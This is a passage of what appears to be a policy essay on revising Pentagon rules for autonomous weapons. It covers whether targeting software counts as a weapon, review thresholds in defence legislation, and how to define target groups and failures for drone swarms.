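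A bad rule in a shared targeting program can also misdirect every weapon that receives its recommendations, whereas one in a missile's seeker affects only that type of missile.

It is hard to decide where the chain begins. A target recommendation may depend on maps, weather forecasts and an intelligence database. If all of these count as parts of a weapon, officials will have to review much of the department's software, and engineers may need permission for a routine map update. A narrower rule could cover only programs that name, rank or recommend targets. It would cover the program that recommends a school as a target, but it could miss an outdated map that labels the school as a barracks. Testers would therefore have to test the targeting program with such maps.

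The main gain from classifying targeting software as a weapon would be to bring it under the directive's rules on design, testing and training, which apply even to weapons exempt from senior review. The software would probably be exempt from that review if an analyst must approve every target, because the whole chain would then be semi-autonomous. Officials who wanted the review would also have to change the exemptions.

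Existing law is only a partial safeguard. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting program with 40 users would fall well below that threshold, even if it sent recommendations to batteries across a whole region. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and that it is unclear how far the assessment rules apply to smaller systems.

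The Coons-Reed bill is unclear on the same point. Its review covers any "artificial intelligence capability" under development or entering service, which should include software that recommends targets. But the bill exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", and a programme office could argue that this covers such software. Congress could resolve this by stating that the exemption doesn't apply to software that selects or recommends targets.

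### The case for smaller changes

Just Security argues that the Pentagon's definitions should be updated rather than overhauled. Programme offices have already classified their weapons under the existing terms, and new categories would force them to reclassify those weapons while the armed services are trying to field drones quickly. An overhaul could also introduce new gaps or give officials a chance to loosen rules that work.

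A small change could have a large effect, as in the case of the drone swarm that arrives 20 minutes after scouts saw a formation of tanks. At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel about 13 kilometres in that time, so the formation could have scattered over more than 500 square kilometres. That is over five times the area the loitering munition searches in hunting mode, and the munition needs the senior review in that mode. It would be odd to treat the swarm as semi-autonomous just because the tanks were in formation when the scouts saw them. If the swarm arrived after only five minutes, the tanks could have spread over about 35 square kilometres, and it would be easier to argue that the operator had selected them.

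The rewrite could settle such cases by adding a limit on time or area to the definition of a "specific target group". A single limit wouldn't suit every target, since ships move more slowly than aircraft and a parked radar may stay put for days. The definition could instead require the operator to select targets again once they might have left the area the operator examined. Drones that searched beyond that area would then count as autonomous.

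A similarly small edit could settle what counts as a failure. If the drafters added "incorrect requirements or target criteria" to the directive's list of causes, the existing duties to minimise failures would clearly apply to the 30-knot rule, even for weapons that don't go through the senior review. Programme offices would still have to find the bad rules, but they could no longer argue that a gun firing on a lifeboat had worked as designed and so hadn't failed.
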